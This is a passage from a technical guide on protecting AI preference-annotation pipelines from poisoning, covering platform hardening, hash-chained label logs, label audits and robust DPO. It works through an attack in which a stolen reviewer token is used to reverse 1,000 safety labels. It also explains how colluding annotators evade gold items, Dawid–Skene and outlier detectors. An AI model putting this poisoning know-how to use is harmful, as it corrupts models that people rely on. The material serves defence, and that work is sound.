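New flaws also keep appearing. CVAT's list of flaws had 22 entries by October 2026, nine of them from that year. This may partly reflect more people looking for them, so it doesn't show that CVAT is becoming less secure.

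### From an annotator's login to an altered model

In the earlier example of 40 annotators and 100,000 preference labels, 1,500 of the labels concern one dangerous subject. An attacker who rents one annotator's account controls about 37 of those, too few to reverse the majority.

If a labelling platform has an account-takeover flaw, an attacker can plant code that runs when a reviewer next opens a page and use it to obtain the reviewer's token. From then on, the platform treats the attacker's requests as the reviewer's.

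The attacker waits until reviewers have approved the 1,500 labels, then reverses 1,000 of them. The labels keep their approved status. If the platform records the edits, they appear under the name of a reviewer whose job includes correcting labels. Changing 1,000 labels by hand at one a minute would take almost 17 hours, but a program with the token could do it in minutes.

The exported file looks normal, with only 1% of its labels flipped. It has the expected 100,000 records in the usual format, and every label is a valid choice of A or B. If the platform showed the answers in random order, the totals for A and B hardly change, because about as many labels flip from A to B as from B to A. If the export contains only one final label for each pair, it also shows no disagreement between annotators.

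On the dangerous subject, though, two thirds of the labels are now false. A reward model trained on the file can learn the wrong preference on that subject and pass it on to the main model. Retesting the people who labelled or reviewed the data would reveal nothing, because they were all honest.

A copy of the labels from the time of approval could still expose the attack, because it would differ from the export in 1,000 places. A record of edits could too, because it would show a burst of changes after approval in one reviewer's name. Both have to be stored where the reviewer's token gives no access.

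### Hardening the platform

The steps below start with the ones that keep attackers out and end with one that catches what they have changed.

1. Close registration and require single sign-on, which lets people log in through one central company account. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Label-Studio package* records that in 2022 versions of Label Studio anyone could create an account by default, which turned a flaw for logged-in users into one for everybody. CVAT had a related problem until version 2.42.0, when people could register with fake email addresses and work as verified users, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-54573*. With single sign-on, disabling the central account stops new logins everywhere. Administrators should check that it also ends open sessions and cancels API tokens, because a token may keep working after its owner has left.

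2. Give each person access only to their assigned tasks. Annotators shouldn't be able to edit guides, add storage, create webhooks or export data, since several of the flaws above depend on one of these permissions. Label Studio's paid edition can make someone an annotator on one project and a reviewer on another, a feature that Label Studio extended to more customers in April 2024. An operation on the free edition may need a separate installation for each group of people. Automated exports need their own account with its own key. HumanSignal offers service accounts for this, which can use the API but can't log in.

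3. Keep safety annotation in a separate installation, with its own database, storage and keys. A separate project or organisation on the same installation is not enough, because CVE-2026-76073 and CVE-2026-85211 cross exactly that boundary. The platform should have read-only access to the source data and write access only to the place where it saves new labels. The storage settings need checking too. Until CVAT 2.19.1, anyone with an account could change where a project kept its data by default, as Intruder's *CVE-2024-47172* describes.

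4. Block outbound requests from the server, apart from a short list of necessary addresses such as the storage and the login service. Label Studio's own protective setting should be on, but HumanSignal's *Security* page lists a flaw from January 2024 that bypassed it. A firewall outside the application would still work if that happened again. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1503* (2026), which covers a similar flaw in Label Studio's storage connections, also recommends restricting outbound connections.

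5. Treat all imported text as untrusted, including prompts, model answers, file names and guides. Before version 1.11.0, Label Studio displayed some imported data without removing code from it, according to GitLab's *CVE-2024-26152* (2024). The safest approach is to display everything as plain text. This is awkward when annotators have to judge a web page that a model has written, so the platform should show such pages in an isolated frame on a different domain, where their code can't use the annotator's session. A content security policy, which tells the browser what code a page may run, adds a second barrier if it is enforced. GitLab's list includes a 2025 flaw in Label Studio where the policy only reported violations.

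6. Install security updates promptly and follow the projects' own announcements. Label Studio announced that version 1.23 fixed the account-takeover flaw. NVD's entry for the flaw, last changed in January 2026, already linked to a patch, but GitLab's entry still said in May that there was no solution. Databases can also err in the other direction. OSV's *CVE-2026-85179* (2026) has an automatically extracted field that lists 1.23.0 as the fix for the webhook flaw, while VulnCheck's *Label Studio through 1.23.0 SSRF via Unvalidated Webhook URL* lists 1.23.0 as affected. An update also doesn't cancel stolen tokens. For the CVAT flaw in files attached to guides, SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-65986* advises replacing the tokens and keys of anyone who may have opened a malicious file, and inspecting existing guides.

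7. Pin dependencies, which means specifying the exact version and hash of every package the platform uses, so that a new release can't install itself. A pinned installation would have ignored the malicious LiteLLM versions behind the Mercor breach. Pinning makes prompt updates harder, so an operation needs a test copy of the platform where it can try urgent fixes the same day. Label Studio 1.23 shows why, because it combined the security fix with a change of operating system in its Docker image (a ready-made package of the software), which could break customised installations. Model files need the same care as packages. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Label-Studio-Ml package* describes an unsafe way of loading them in an example from Label Studio's machine-learning add-on, though an attacker would need local access.

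8. Require a second person to approve each export. This person should not be the one who prepared it, and should have a report of the labels that changed after approval, broken down by subject. Suppose reviewers normally change 1% of labels after approval. On a subject with 1,500 labels, the approver would expect about 15 late changes, so the 1,000 in the attack above would be obvious. Without the breakdown, the approver would see about 2% instead of 1% for the whole dataset, which is easier to explain away.

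The report in the last step is reliable only if the record of edits is accurate, and an intruder who can change stored labels may also be able to change that record.

### A label log with chained hashes

An append-only log adds a new entry for every label and every correction, and never replaces an old one. To make tampering visible, each entry can include a hash, a short value computed from data so that almost any change to the data gives a different value. In a chained log, each hash depends on the new record and the previous hash:

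new hash = H(previous hash, new record)

A real log would use a standard function such as SHA-256. A toy version shows the principle with ordinary arithmetic. The record is the annotator's number followed by 1 for answer A or 2 for answer B, so annotator 7 choosing B gives 72. The new hash is the remainder after dividing by 997:

new hash = (31 × previous hash + record) mod 997

The fifth column shows the hashes that four labels produce, starting from zero. The last column shows the recalculated hashes if someone later changes the second label from B to A.

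| Entry | Annotator | Label | Record | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | A | 121 | 121 | 121 |
| 2 | 7 | B, later A | 72, later 71 | 832 | 831 |
| 3 | 30 | A | 301 | 171 | 140 |
| 4 | 7 | A | 71 | 387 | 423 |

An intruder who changes only the label leaves a stored hash of 832 next to a record that gives 831. An intruder with full control of the database can recalculate every later hash, and the log will then be consistent again. But if the requester had already received the last hash, 387, the new value of 423 would expose the change. (The toy formula is easy to fool with a second change that cancels the first. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.)

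The platform therefore has to send its latest hash regularly to someone its administrators don't control. An intruder could then rewrite only the labels added since the last hash was sent without being detected. If annotators produce 100,000 labels over 30 working days, that is at most about 3,300 labels with a daily hash, or about 420 with an hourly hash over an eight-hour day.

| Event | Does the log reveal it? |
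|---|---|
| Someone edits, deletes or reorders old entries in the database | Yes |
| Someone rewrites the log and recalculates the hashes | Yes, if an earlier hash is stored elsewhere |
| Someone deletes the newest entries | Only if a hash that covers them is stored elsewhere |
| Someone alters the exported file | Yes, if the requester rebuilds the labels from the log and compares them |
| Someone replaces the image or text behind a label | Only if the record includes a hash of what the annotator saw |
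| An intruder changes labels through a reviewer's account | The chain stays valid, but the changes appear as new entries after approval |
| Malicious code changes a label before the platform logs it | No |
| A valid account enters a false label | No |

The last row shows the log's main limit. If annotator 7 chooses B dishonestly, the log preserves a false label and the hashes still match. The log can prove which account entered the label and when, but not who was using the account.

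Each log record should include the task number, the account, the time, the version of the labelling rule, and a hash of the prompt and answers. The account should appear as a random number, with the annotator's name kept in a separate file, so that a former annotator's personal data can be deleted without breaking the hash chain that links the records.

The exported dataset needs its own hash. The vendor sends the hash through a different channel from the file, and the requester recalculates it on arrival and again just before training. A match shows that nobody has changed the file since the export. This check would not have detected the attack above, because the attacker changed the labels before the export.

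### What a customer can verify

A requester can run a labelling tool on its own servers, rent one as a hosted service, or let the vendor use its own platform. The choice determines who must install updates and how much the requester can check.

| | Self-hosted tool | Hosted service | Vendor's own platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who installs updates | The requester | The service provider | The vendor |
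| Who can change stored labels | The requester's administrators | The provider's administrators, and the requester's | The vendor's administrators |
| Do other customers share the installation? | No, unless the requester invites them | Often | Often |
| What the requester can check directly | Version, settings, database, server logs and, for open-source tools, the code | Its own users and settings, and whatever logs the provider offers | Delivered files |
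| What it has to take on trust | The skill of its own staff | Update dates, separation between customers, staff access | Nearly everything before delivery |

Self-hosting suits a requester that has people to maintain the software. A Label Studio installation with one organisation and a strict firewall is at little risk from flaws that let one organisation's users attack another, even if those flaws are unpatched. A neglected installation is worse than a well-run hosted service, because nobody else will turn on protective settings or install updates. Self-hosting also keeps the labels out of a vendor's systems, so a vendor breach like Mercor's would not expose them.

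The provider of a hosted service can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, but until it does, that flaw may expose them all. With the provider's permission, the requester can test part of the separation between customers by opening two trial organisations and asking a security tester to try to reach one from the other. This would reveal a flaw like CVE-2026-76073, though not every flaw of its kind.

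Vendors' own platforms are the hardest to judge. Outsiders can't inspect the code, and a vendor can fix a private flaw without announcing it, so the platforms' small number of public CVE entries compared with Label Studio or CVAT is weak evidence that they are secure. A requester can ask for a recent report by an independent tester, a list of people with administrator access, and the date the vendor installed a particular fix. The tester's report is the most useful of these if it covers changes to labels as well as data theft.

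The requester can also reduce how much it has to trust the vendor. The contract can require the platform to copy each label to the requester's storage as soon as the annotator submits it, with permission to add files there but not to change or delete them. The requester then compares these copies with the final delivery and asks the vendor to explain any differences, most of which will be honest corrections by reviewers. This works with any of the three arrangements and doesn't require access to the vendor's code, but someone has to check the differences before training starts.

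## Auditing labels before training

A tamper-proof log preserves deliberately false labels too, so someone still has to examine the labels before training starts. Reviewers rarely have time to check every label, but they can draw samples, plant test items, compare annotators with one another, or use a model to flag suspicious labels.

### How many labels to check

If a share q of the labels is bad and a reviewer checks n of them at random, the chance of drawing at least one bad label is

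1 − (1 − q)^n

At q = 0.5%, which was enough for an informed attack on DPO, checking 100 labels gives only a 39% chance of including a bad one. Raising that chance to 95% takes 598 checks. The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad label they check. A reviewer who misses half of them needs about 1,200 checks for a 95% chance of catching one.

When the false labels concern one subject, sampling by subject finds them with far fewer checks. In the attack described in the previous section, 1,000 of the 1,500 labels on a dangerous subject were false, and these false labels made up 1% of the whole dataset. A random sample of 100 labels from the whole dataset would miss all of them 37% of the time, while five random checks within the subject would find at least one 99.6% of the time.

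Sampling a fixed number of labels from each annotator makes it easier to spot problems in one person's work. Suppose 20 annotators share the work equally and one falsifies 10% of their labels, or 0.5% of the total. Checking 30 of that person's labels has about a 96% chance of finding a bad one. Checking 30 from everyone takes 600 checks, however, so a reviewer who doesn't know whom to suspect saves no work. Three bad labels in a pooled sample of 600 would suggest a good batch, but if all three were among one person's 30, they would be a reason to look further. A fixed number per person also covers people who do little work, since someone who supplied 1% of the labels would contribute only about six to the pooled sample.

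A single error is weak evidence of sabotage, because honest annotators make many. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people rechecked 100 random comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and judged 13 to be wrong. At that rate, 30 honest labels would contain at least one error 98% of the time. To tell an ordinary annotator from one who also falsifies a tenth of their labels, a reviewer needs to check about 110 labels per person. The reviewer would then have an 80% chance of catching the saboteur and a 5% chance of suspecting an honest person, or about ten false suspicions among 200 honest annotators. Reviewers should therefore count severe errors separately, such as a preference for dangerous instructions over a refusal. Honest annotators make these much less often, so even one justifies a closer look.

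Reviewers make mistakes too. If they catch a share s of the bad labels and wrongly flag a share f of the good ones, the true share of bad labels is

(share flagged − f) / (s − f)

If a reviewer flags 80% of wrong labels (s) and 5% of correct ones (f), flagging 14% of a sample implies an error rate of 12%. Flagging 5.4% implies an error rate of only about 0.5%, and nearly all of those flags are wrong. To estimate s and f, the requester needs some items for which experts have settled the answer. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on human checks of AI outputs, points out that one judgement per item generally can't establish the true accuracy if the reviewers' reliability is unknown.

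### Gold items

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) requires gold items in preference annotation to have an almost certain correct answer and to look like ordinary tasks.

Certainty matters because an annotator who chooses at random is hard to spot on close questions. If attentive people pick the better answer 95% of the time, 11 items are enough to distinguish them from someone tossing a coin, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. If only 60% of them do, it takes about 270 items. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) similarly finds that good and poor annotators are harder to tell apart the more alike their behaviour is.

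Liu and colleagues found suitable items with little effort by having a reward model score the pairs and keeping those with the most certain results. In most of their six datasets, the model agreed with the human label on more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. They suggest that experts then make the final selection. This step is essential for security because a reward model that has learnt a bias can be wrong even when its result is highly certain.

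The researchers used 90 annotators on Prolific to compare these realistic items with the obvious tests common in surveys, such as an instruction to select the first option. The realistic items were better at separating accurate annotators from inaccurate ones.

Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold items. When pay depends on the result, adding more improves the check only slowly, because annotators adjust their effort to what they need to pass. In their mathematical model, the variance of the pass-or-fail result with n gold items shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 25 items to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4.

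The placement of gold items matters as much as their number. Suppose an annotator has 500 tasks, 25 of them gold, and lies only about a subject that makes up 1.5% of the work. If the platform scatters the gold items at random, there is a 69% chance that none will cover that subject. The requester therefore needs gold items for each sensitive subject, including borderline cases, and should spread them over the whole project.

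An attacker who can recognise the tests can pass them and falsify everything else. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, by Checco, Bates and Demartini, shows that colluding workers can infer which items are gold because the requester has only a limited supply. Suppose each ordinary pair goes to one annotator, while every annotator also receives 50 gold pairs from a shared pool of 100. Any pair that two annotators share must be gold, so five colluders could recognise about 94% of the gold pairs they receive. With a pool of 2,000, they would recognise less than 10%. Sending some ordinary pairs to several annotators also helps, because a shared pair might then not be gold.

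A large pool of gold items is expensive if experts have to write each one. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) discusses generating them with a program as a cheaper alternative. For instance, a program could change the dose in a verified medical answer and pair the two versions. Experts would still need to check that the altered answer is worse.

### Repeated items

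Repeated items are useful for testing a labelling rule, and they can also be mixed into normal work. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend rewording the repeats, leaving time between them and changing their order.

The reviewer should compare how often each annotator gives conflicting ratings with the rate among colleagues who saw similar items, since a strict fixed limit would exclude too many people. The median annotator gave conflicting ratings on 56% of the similar pairs they rated in the PRISM data, and on 37% in PluriHarms.

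A variant uses two prompts, one clearly more harmful than the other. The requester only has to know which should score higher, not the correct score for either. On such pairs in PluriHarms, annotators scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases.

None of these tests catches a saboteur who gives the same false label every time.

### Dawid–Skene, step by step

When several people label the same items, the requester can estimate the correct labels and each person's error rates together. The Dawid–Skene method, which dates from 1979, works in a loop:

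1. Take the majority vote on each item as a first estimate of its true label.
2. Use these estimates to draw up an error table for each annotator, showing how often they choose each label when the true label is "safe" and when it is "unsafe".
3. Estimate each item's label again, giving every vote the weight that the annotator's error table justifies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

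Suppose three annotators label 2,000 prompts, half of them unsafe. Annotator 1 catches 90% of the unsafe prompts, and annotators 2 and 3 each catch 50%. Each of the three wrongly flags 10% of the safe prompts, and their errors are independent. The calculation uses only their votes.

On 306 prompts, only annotator 1 votes "unsafe". The majority vote marks all of these safe, although 225 of them are unsafe. Over the whole set, it puts 728 prompts in the unsafe group and 1,272 in the safe group. The first error tables follow from that division, and for a prompt that only annotator 1 flags they give these odds of being unsafe:

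(728 / 1,272) × (0.953 / 0.241) × (0.321 / 0.917)² ≈ 0.28

The second factor is for annotator 1's vote, and the squared factor is for the other two votes. Odds of 0.28 correspond to a probability of 22%. Further rounds correct the tables and raise this figure:

| Estimate | First round | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts that annotator 1 catches | 95% | 90% |
| Safe prompts that annotator 1 wrongly flags | 24% | 10% |
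| Unsafe prompts that annotators 2 and 3 each catch | 68% | 50% |
| Safe prompts that annotators 2 and 3 each wrongly flag | 8% | 10% |
| Chance that a prompt is unsafe if only annotator 1 flags it | 22% | 74% |

The last column matches the true figures. The majority vote gets 328 of the 2,000 labels wrong, and Dawid–Skene gets 184 wrong. Real data fit less neatly because annotators tend to make mistakes on the same difficult items, while Dawid–Skene assumes that their errors are independent given the true label.

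Colluders break this assumption deliberately. Suppose three honest annotators each label 70% of items correctly, and two colluders agree on a random label for each item. The colluders supply two of the three votes needed for a majority, so each matches the majority on 82% of items, compared with 69% for each honest annotator. The method therefore gives each colluder a weight of about 1.48 and each honest annotator about 0.78. Together, the two colluders outweigh the three honest annotators by 2.97 to 2.33.

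After more rounds, the colluders appear to be always right and the honest annotators appear to be guessing. The more sophisticated method gets half of the final labels wrong, compared with 34% for a plain majority vote.

Related methods have the same weakness. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) tested two that combine workers' numerical estimates and found that a minority of malicious workers could substantially increase the error. One of its defences limits how far malicious workers can shift the combined result, and the other removes suspected attackers before combining the estimates.

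A requester who uses Dawid–Skene can include gold items and hold their labels fixed in every round, which gives the error tables a reliable reference point. The requester should also look for pairs of annotators who agree suspiciously often. In the example, two honest annotators agree on 58% of items, while the colluders agree on all of them.

### Confident learning and AI reviewers

Most preference pairs have only one label, so the requester would have to buy more to use Dawid–Skene. Confident learning instead compares each label with a model's prediction.

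The reviewer divides the data into, for example, five parts, trains a classifier on four and uses it to predict the labels in the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every item a prediction from a classifier that did not train on it. For each label, the reviewer then sets a threshold equal to the average probability that the classifier gives that label on items that carry it. If this average is 0.60 for "unsafe", an item labelled "safe" becomes suspect when the classifier gives it a 0.65 probability of being unsafe, but not at 0.55. Separate thresholds allow for a classifier that generally gives one label lower probabilities than the other. The number of suspect items under each label also gives an estimate of how often annotators confuse the two.

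For a security audit, all of one annotator's labels should go into the same part of the data. Otherwise the classifier trains on most of a hostile annotator's false labels before it is used to check the rest. Annotators who collude can still teach the classifier their pattern if their work is spread over all five parts.

In preference data, the labels "A" and "B" only record the positions of the answers, so the method reduces to measuring the probability the model assigns to the recorded choice. Min and colleagues tested a score of this kind, along with other simple measures, on labels they had flipped to favour long or flattering answers. These measures reached an AUC of only about 0.6. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen false label is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

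A large language model can also judge labels directly, but its disagreement with an annotator is weak evidence of an error. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit at Google in which three models disagreed with the human label on about 37% of the test pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. That is about twice the error rate the paper estimated for random pairs. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped every label that its model disagreed with, 25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in a dataset of summaries called TL;DR. Models trained on the flipped labels with DPO did better than models trained on the originals. This suggests that the flips corrected more labels than they spoiled, but it is little evidence that any particular flip was right.

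On subjective questions, the AI reviewer has to tell an unreasonable label from an unusual opinion. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) asks a model to copy the existing label and treats failure to do so as a sign that the label doesn't fit the text. People who checked the results found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o could separate reasonable from unreasonable labels this way, while two weaker models could not do this well enough. But replacing or removing the suspect labels changed a classifier's score by no more than about one point.

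AI reviewers are more useful for deciding which labels people should check. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), a model proposes labels with a confidence score, and people check enough of them to hold the error rate near a chosen target. Error rates on four labelling problems were generally close to the target, although the most efficient method exceeded it somewhat on an image dataset. The approach treats the human label as correct, so it can't protect against a hostile checker. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) used models to direct human relabelling of logic problems. This relied on the models rarely flagging correct items, which the paper advises testing on a small sample of any new dataset.

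### Error rates in real datasets

Audits of public datasets give an idea of how many bad labels to expect without any attack:

| Data | Who judged the labels | Random sample | Labels flagged by the audit method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness (Min and colleagues) | People | 13% of 100 wrong | 47% of 100 wrong |
| HH-RLHF, training set (Song and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.9% of 1,490 wrong | 32.4% of 8,485 wrong |
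| HH-RLHF, test set (Song and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.4% wrong | 31.5% of 450 wrong |
| HelpSteer2, answers with the top rating (Song and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7% of 70 pairs contradictory | 25.7% of 70 pairs contradictory |

Unlike the other figures, the HelpSteer2 figures measure how often an answer with the top rating had the same flaw as a similar answer with a low rating. The confirmed cases included invented citations and wrong calendar dates. Song and colleagues also found that some annotators in HH-RLHF had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal.

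The number of confirmed errors depends heavily on how strict the judge is. When Song and colleagues gave the test pairs to two more models, from Meta and Anthropic, all three agreed on only 48% of them. Gemini alone had confirmed 191 errors, at least two models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38. The human check by Min and colleagues was small, and 18 of its 100 random pairs were classed as ties. An error rate of 10% to 20% for this dataset is therefore plausible but uncertain, and newer commercial data could be much better or worse.

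The labelling method can also make safety labels wrong. *Protect* (2025) reports that many labels in the public safety datasets it examined depended on keywords rather than context, which led to false alarms and missed harmful content.

These ordinary errors make poisoning hard to find. If 13% of 100,000 labels are wrong by accident and an attacker falsifies another 500, a reviewer who could identify every wrong label would still find about 26 accidental errors for each deliberate one.

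### Searching for poisoned labels

*SAFER* (2025) observes that researchers have studied attacks on preference data more than ways of detecting them. Its method looks for safety-related features inside a reward model and uses them to pick out the comparisons that matter most.

Influence functions estimate how each training label affects the model's results on a small set of trusted examples. For each label, the reviewer calculates

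influence = −g_trusted · H⁻¹ · g_label

Each g is a gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and H describes how the loss curves. A positive influence means that training on the label makes the model worse on the trusted examples. If we ignore H and the trusted gradient is (1, 0.5), a label with gradient (0.8, 0.2) has an influence of −0.9 and is helpful, while one with the opposite gradient, (−0.8, −0.2), has an influence of +0.9 and is suspect.

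Min and colleagues tested whether influence functions could find biased labels in a set of 15,000 comparisons. They flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, or 4.17% to favour flattering ones. Influence functions reached an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery, and caught more of the flips than GPT-4o at the same false-alarm rate. As few as 50 trusted examples were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With examples from a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.62. Preparing 100,000 comparisons took about 11 hours, after which each calculation took less than two minutes.

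A detector with an AUC of 0.80 still raises many false alarms. If the scores of good and false labels follow bell curves of equal width, the detector catches about 46% of the false labels while flagging 10% of the good ones. Among 100,000 labels with 500 false ones, it would flag about 230 false labels and 9,950 good ones, so only about one in 44 flagged labels would be false.

Flags are much more useful when grouped by annotator. Suppose 200 annotators each label 500 items. An honest annotator would collect about 50 flags, and one who falsified every label would collect about 230. A saboteur who falsified only 50 labels would collect about 68, roughly the highest number that chance would produce among 200 honest annotators. Grouping the flags by subject as well could expose this saboteur.

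Results on other kinds of data are mixed. *f-INE* (2025) looked for planted instructions that made a model more negative about Joe Biden or abortion. For Biden, a reviewer who checked the 20% of items with the highest influence would have found more than 60% of the planted ones, compared with 44% using an older method. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) removed 10% of the TL;DR comparisons, chosen by influence, and raised the reward model's accuracy by only 1.5%.

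Outlier detectors look for comparisons that differ statistically from clean ones, so a careful attacker can evade them by making poisoned comparisons look similar to clean ones. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested several detectors on poisoned comparisons between images. Those based on reward scores caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned comparisons at a 5% false-alarm rate, and others did worse than guessing. At those rates, screening 100,000 comparisons that included 500 poisoned ones would catch at most 43 of the 500 and wrongly flag almost 5,000 clean ones.

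Song and colleagues checked the label on each comparison against its neighbours, the 15 examples in the dataset with the most similar prompts. They measured how much showing a model each neighbour and its label changed the model's confidence in the original label. They flagged the comparisons with the most extreme average changes in either direction, and gave each one to Gemini with the neighbour that contradicted it most. Scoring 160,800 comparisons took less than ten hours on one graphics processor. Many of the flagged labels looked normal on their own, and filters that judge each label separately missed more than 99% of one of the two flagged groups.

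This method found natural errors, but nobody has shown that it finds deliberate ones. An attacker could choose rare subjects, where there are few similar prompts whose labels could contradict a false one. Song and colleagues exempted the most isolated 1.5% of prompts from deletion to keep unusual but valid material, which would also protect any false labels on those prompts. Colluders could write many similar prompts so that their false labels agree with those of neighbouring prompts.

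Kusaka and colleagues showed that different sets of label flips can produce the same reward model. An attacker could therefore pick the set that looks least suspicious, and a reviewer can't always trace a corrupted reward model back to the flipped labels.

### What each method catches

| Method | Careless | Biased | Hostile | Colluding | Main cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the whole batch | Yes | If the reviewer doesn't share the bias | If false labels are common | If false labels are common | Reviewers' time | Rare false labels on one subject |
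| Sample by annotator and subject | Yes | If the reviewer doesn't share the bias | Often | Often | More of reviewers' time | Errors that reviewers can't recognise |
| Gold items | Yes | If the items test for it | If they can't recognise the items | Poorly, once they compare tasks | Experts' time | Subjects without gold items |
| Repeated items | Yes | No | Rarely | Rarely | Extra labels | Consistent false labels |
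| Dawid–Skene | Yes | If few share the bias | If they work alone | No, and may favour them | Several votes per item | Errors that annotators share |
| Confident learning | Partly | Weakly | Weakly | Poorly | Computing | Patterns the classifier has learnt |
| Comparison with neighbours | Yes | Partly | Untested | Untested | Computing, then an AI or human judge | Rare subjects, groups of matching false labels |
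| Influence functions | Partly | If the trusted examples test for it | Partly | Partly | Trusted examples, computing | Harm that the trusted examples don't cover |

Sampling labels by annotator and subject is the best starting point for most operations, because it works against every kind of actor and needs no special software. Gold items on sensitive subjects come next. The model-based methods are most useful for deciding what to review in the remaining time.

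### Accept, relabel, quarantine or discard

The requester should set its limits before seeing the results, so that a delivery deadline doesn't influence them. Published standards have their own thresholds for batches, but a requester can set stricter ones for severe errors. Two reviewers should judge each sampled item without seeing the original label or the annotator's identity, and a third should settle disagreements. The decision then follows in this order:

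1. Discard the batch if nobody can tell how far the damage extends. This applies if stored labels differ from the requester's own copies without explanation, if someone changed the labelling rule without permission and the affected work can't be separated, or if severe errors come from many annotators and subjects. The requester should keep a copy as evidence, outside the training system.

2. Quarantine an annotator's work if severe errors cluster in it, or if that person's error rate is well above that of colleagues with similar tasks. The same applies to a group whose members agree suspiciously often. Quarantine keeps the labels out of training while reviewers check them.

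3. Relabel if the errors are confined to one subject or come from an unclear rule. The new annotators should use the corrected rule and should not see the old labels. Automatic deletion is quicker but wasteful. When Song and colleagues deleted flagged comparisons without further review, 4,969 of the 8,344 they removed were ones that Gemini had judged consistent.

4. Accept the rest if a fresh random sample contains no severe errors and each sensitive subject passes its own check. With 598 clean checks, the requester can be 95% confident that the rate of severe errors is below 0.5%, provided the reviewers would have recognised them.

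Suppose a vendor delivers 20,000 labels from 40 annotators. Reviewers check a random sample of 600 and find one severe error, in a label on a medicine. They then check 60 of the 300 labels on medicines and find nine severe errors. Eight of the nine are among the ten sampled labels from one annotator, who supplied 50 of the 300. The requester quarantines all 500 of that annotator's labels and sends the other 250 labels on medicines for relabelling. It then samples another 598 labels from the remaining 19,250 and accepts the 19,250 only if the sample contains no severe errors.

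## Training and testing a model when some labels may be bad

An audit reduces the number of bad labels but can't prove that none remain. In the last example, even if a sample of 598 labels contained no severe errors, the 19,250 labels that the requester accepted could still contain about 96. Developers can partly compensate during training by changing the loss or the way they combine labels, and can then test the finished model. They can also retrain without the suspect labels if someone later discovers a hostile annotator or a break-in.

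### Correcting for random flips

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed the DPO loss to allow for labels that flip at random. If ε is the chance that a label has flipped, the loss for a label that favours answer A is

loss = [(1 − ε) × L(A over B) − ε × L(B over A)] / (1 − 2ε)

where L is the ordinary DPO loss for a label in that direction. Suppose A really is better. With probability 1 − ε the label favours A and the formula applies as it stands. With probability ε the label favours B and the two losses swap places. On average, the L(B over A) terms cancel, because one is −ε(1 − ε) and the other +ε(1 − ε). The L(A over B) terms add up to [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε), which equals 1. The average is therefore exactly the loss that a correct label would have given.

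The correction also changes how hard each label pulls on the score gap between the answers. Suppose every annotator prefers A but one label in ten flips, and the gap has reached 2.20:

| Loss | Pull of a correct label | Pull of a flipped label | Average pull towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, no flips | 0.1 | None | 0.1 |
| Ordinary DPO, 10% flips | 0.1 | 0.9 the wrong way | 0 |
| Robust DPO, 10% flips | 0.225 | 1.025 the wrong way | 0.1 |

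Ordinary DPO stops widening the gap at this point, while robust DPO keeps widening it as if the labels were clean. However, each flipped label does more damage under robust DPO, and the correct labels make up for this only because they outnumber the flipped ones.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO by training GPT-2 large to write positive film reviews after flipping labels with a probability of 40%. Robust DPO scored 0.99 on average, the same as ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. Ordinary DPO trained on the flipped labels scored 0.88. Conservative DPO, an older method, scored 0.83. It adds the loss for the opposite label, whereas robust DPO subtracts it.

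They also trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data without flipping any labels, and had GPT-4 compare the model's answers with the ones annotators had preferred. Robust DPO improved the model's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO. They didn't know the true error rate, so they had tried values of ε from 0.1 to 0.4 on a smaller model. The best was 0.1, which is close to the 13% error rate from the small human recheck of Anthropic's helpfulness data.

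By their estimate, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels, where ε is the fraction of labels that are flipped. That is about 1.6 times as many labels at a 10% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

### Flips that an attacker chooses

Robust DPO relies on every label having the same chance of flipping, and an attacker can concentrate the flips on one subject. If the real flip rate on a subject is f, the formula makes the model train as though the rate were

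(f − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.1, robust DPO reduces an actual false-label rate of 10% to an effective rate of 0%, as intended, and 30% to 25%. But it leaves 50% unchanged and raises 67% to 71%. It would therefore slightly strengthen the earlier attack on a labelling platform, in which two thirds of the labels on one subject were false.

Another approach limits how much harm any flipped label can do. It uses the earlier result from Yang and colleagues that, in a simplified model, each flip has a fixed effect. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), the developer gives every comparison an impact score, which is β times the distance between the features of its two answers. The score doesn't depend on which answer the annotator chose, so an attacker can't change it by flipping the label. Without trying to identify the false labels,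 the developer removes the K highest-scoring comparisons, where K is an upper limit on the number of false labels. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 comparisons from a Stanford dataset with 30% of the labels flipped, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured how far each model ended up from one trained on clean labels:

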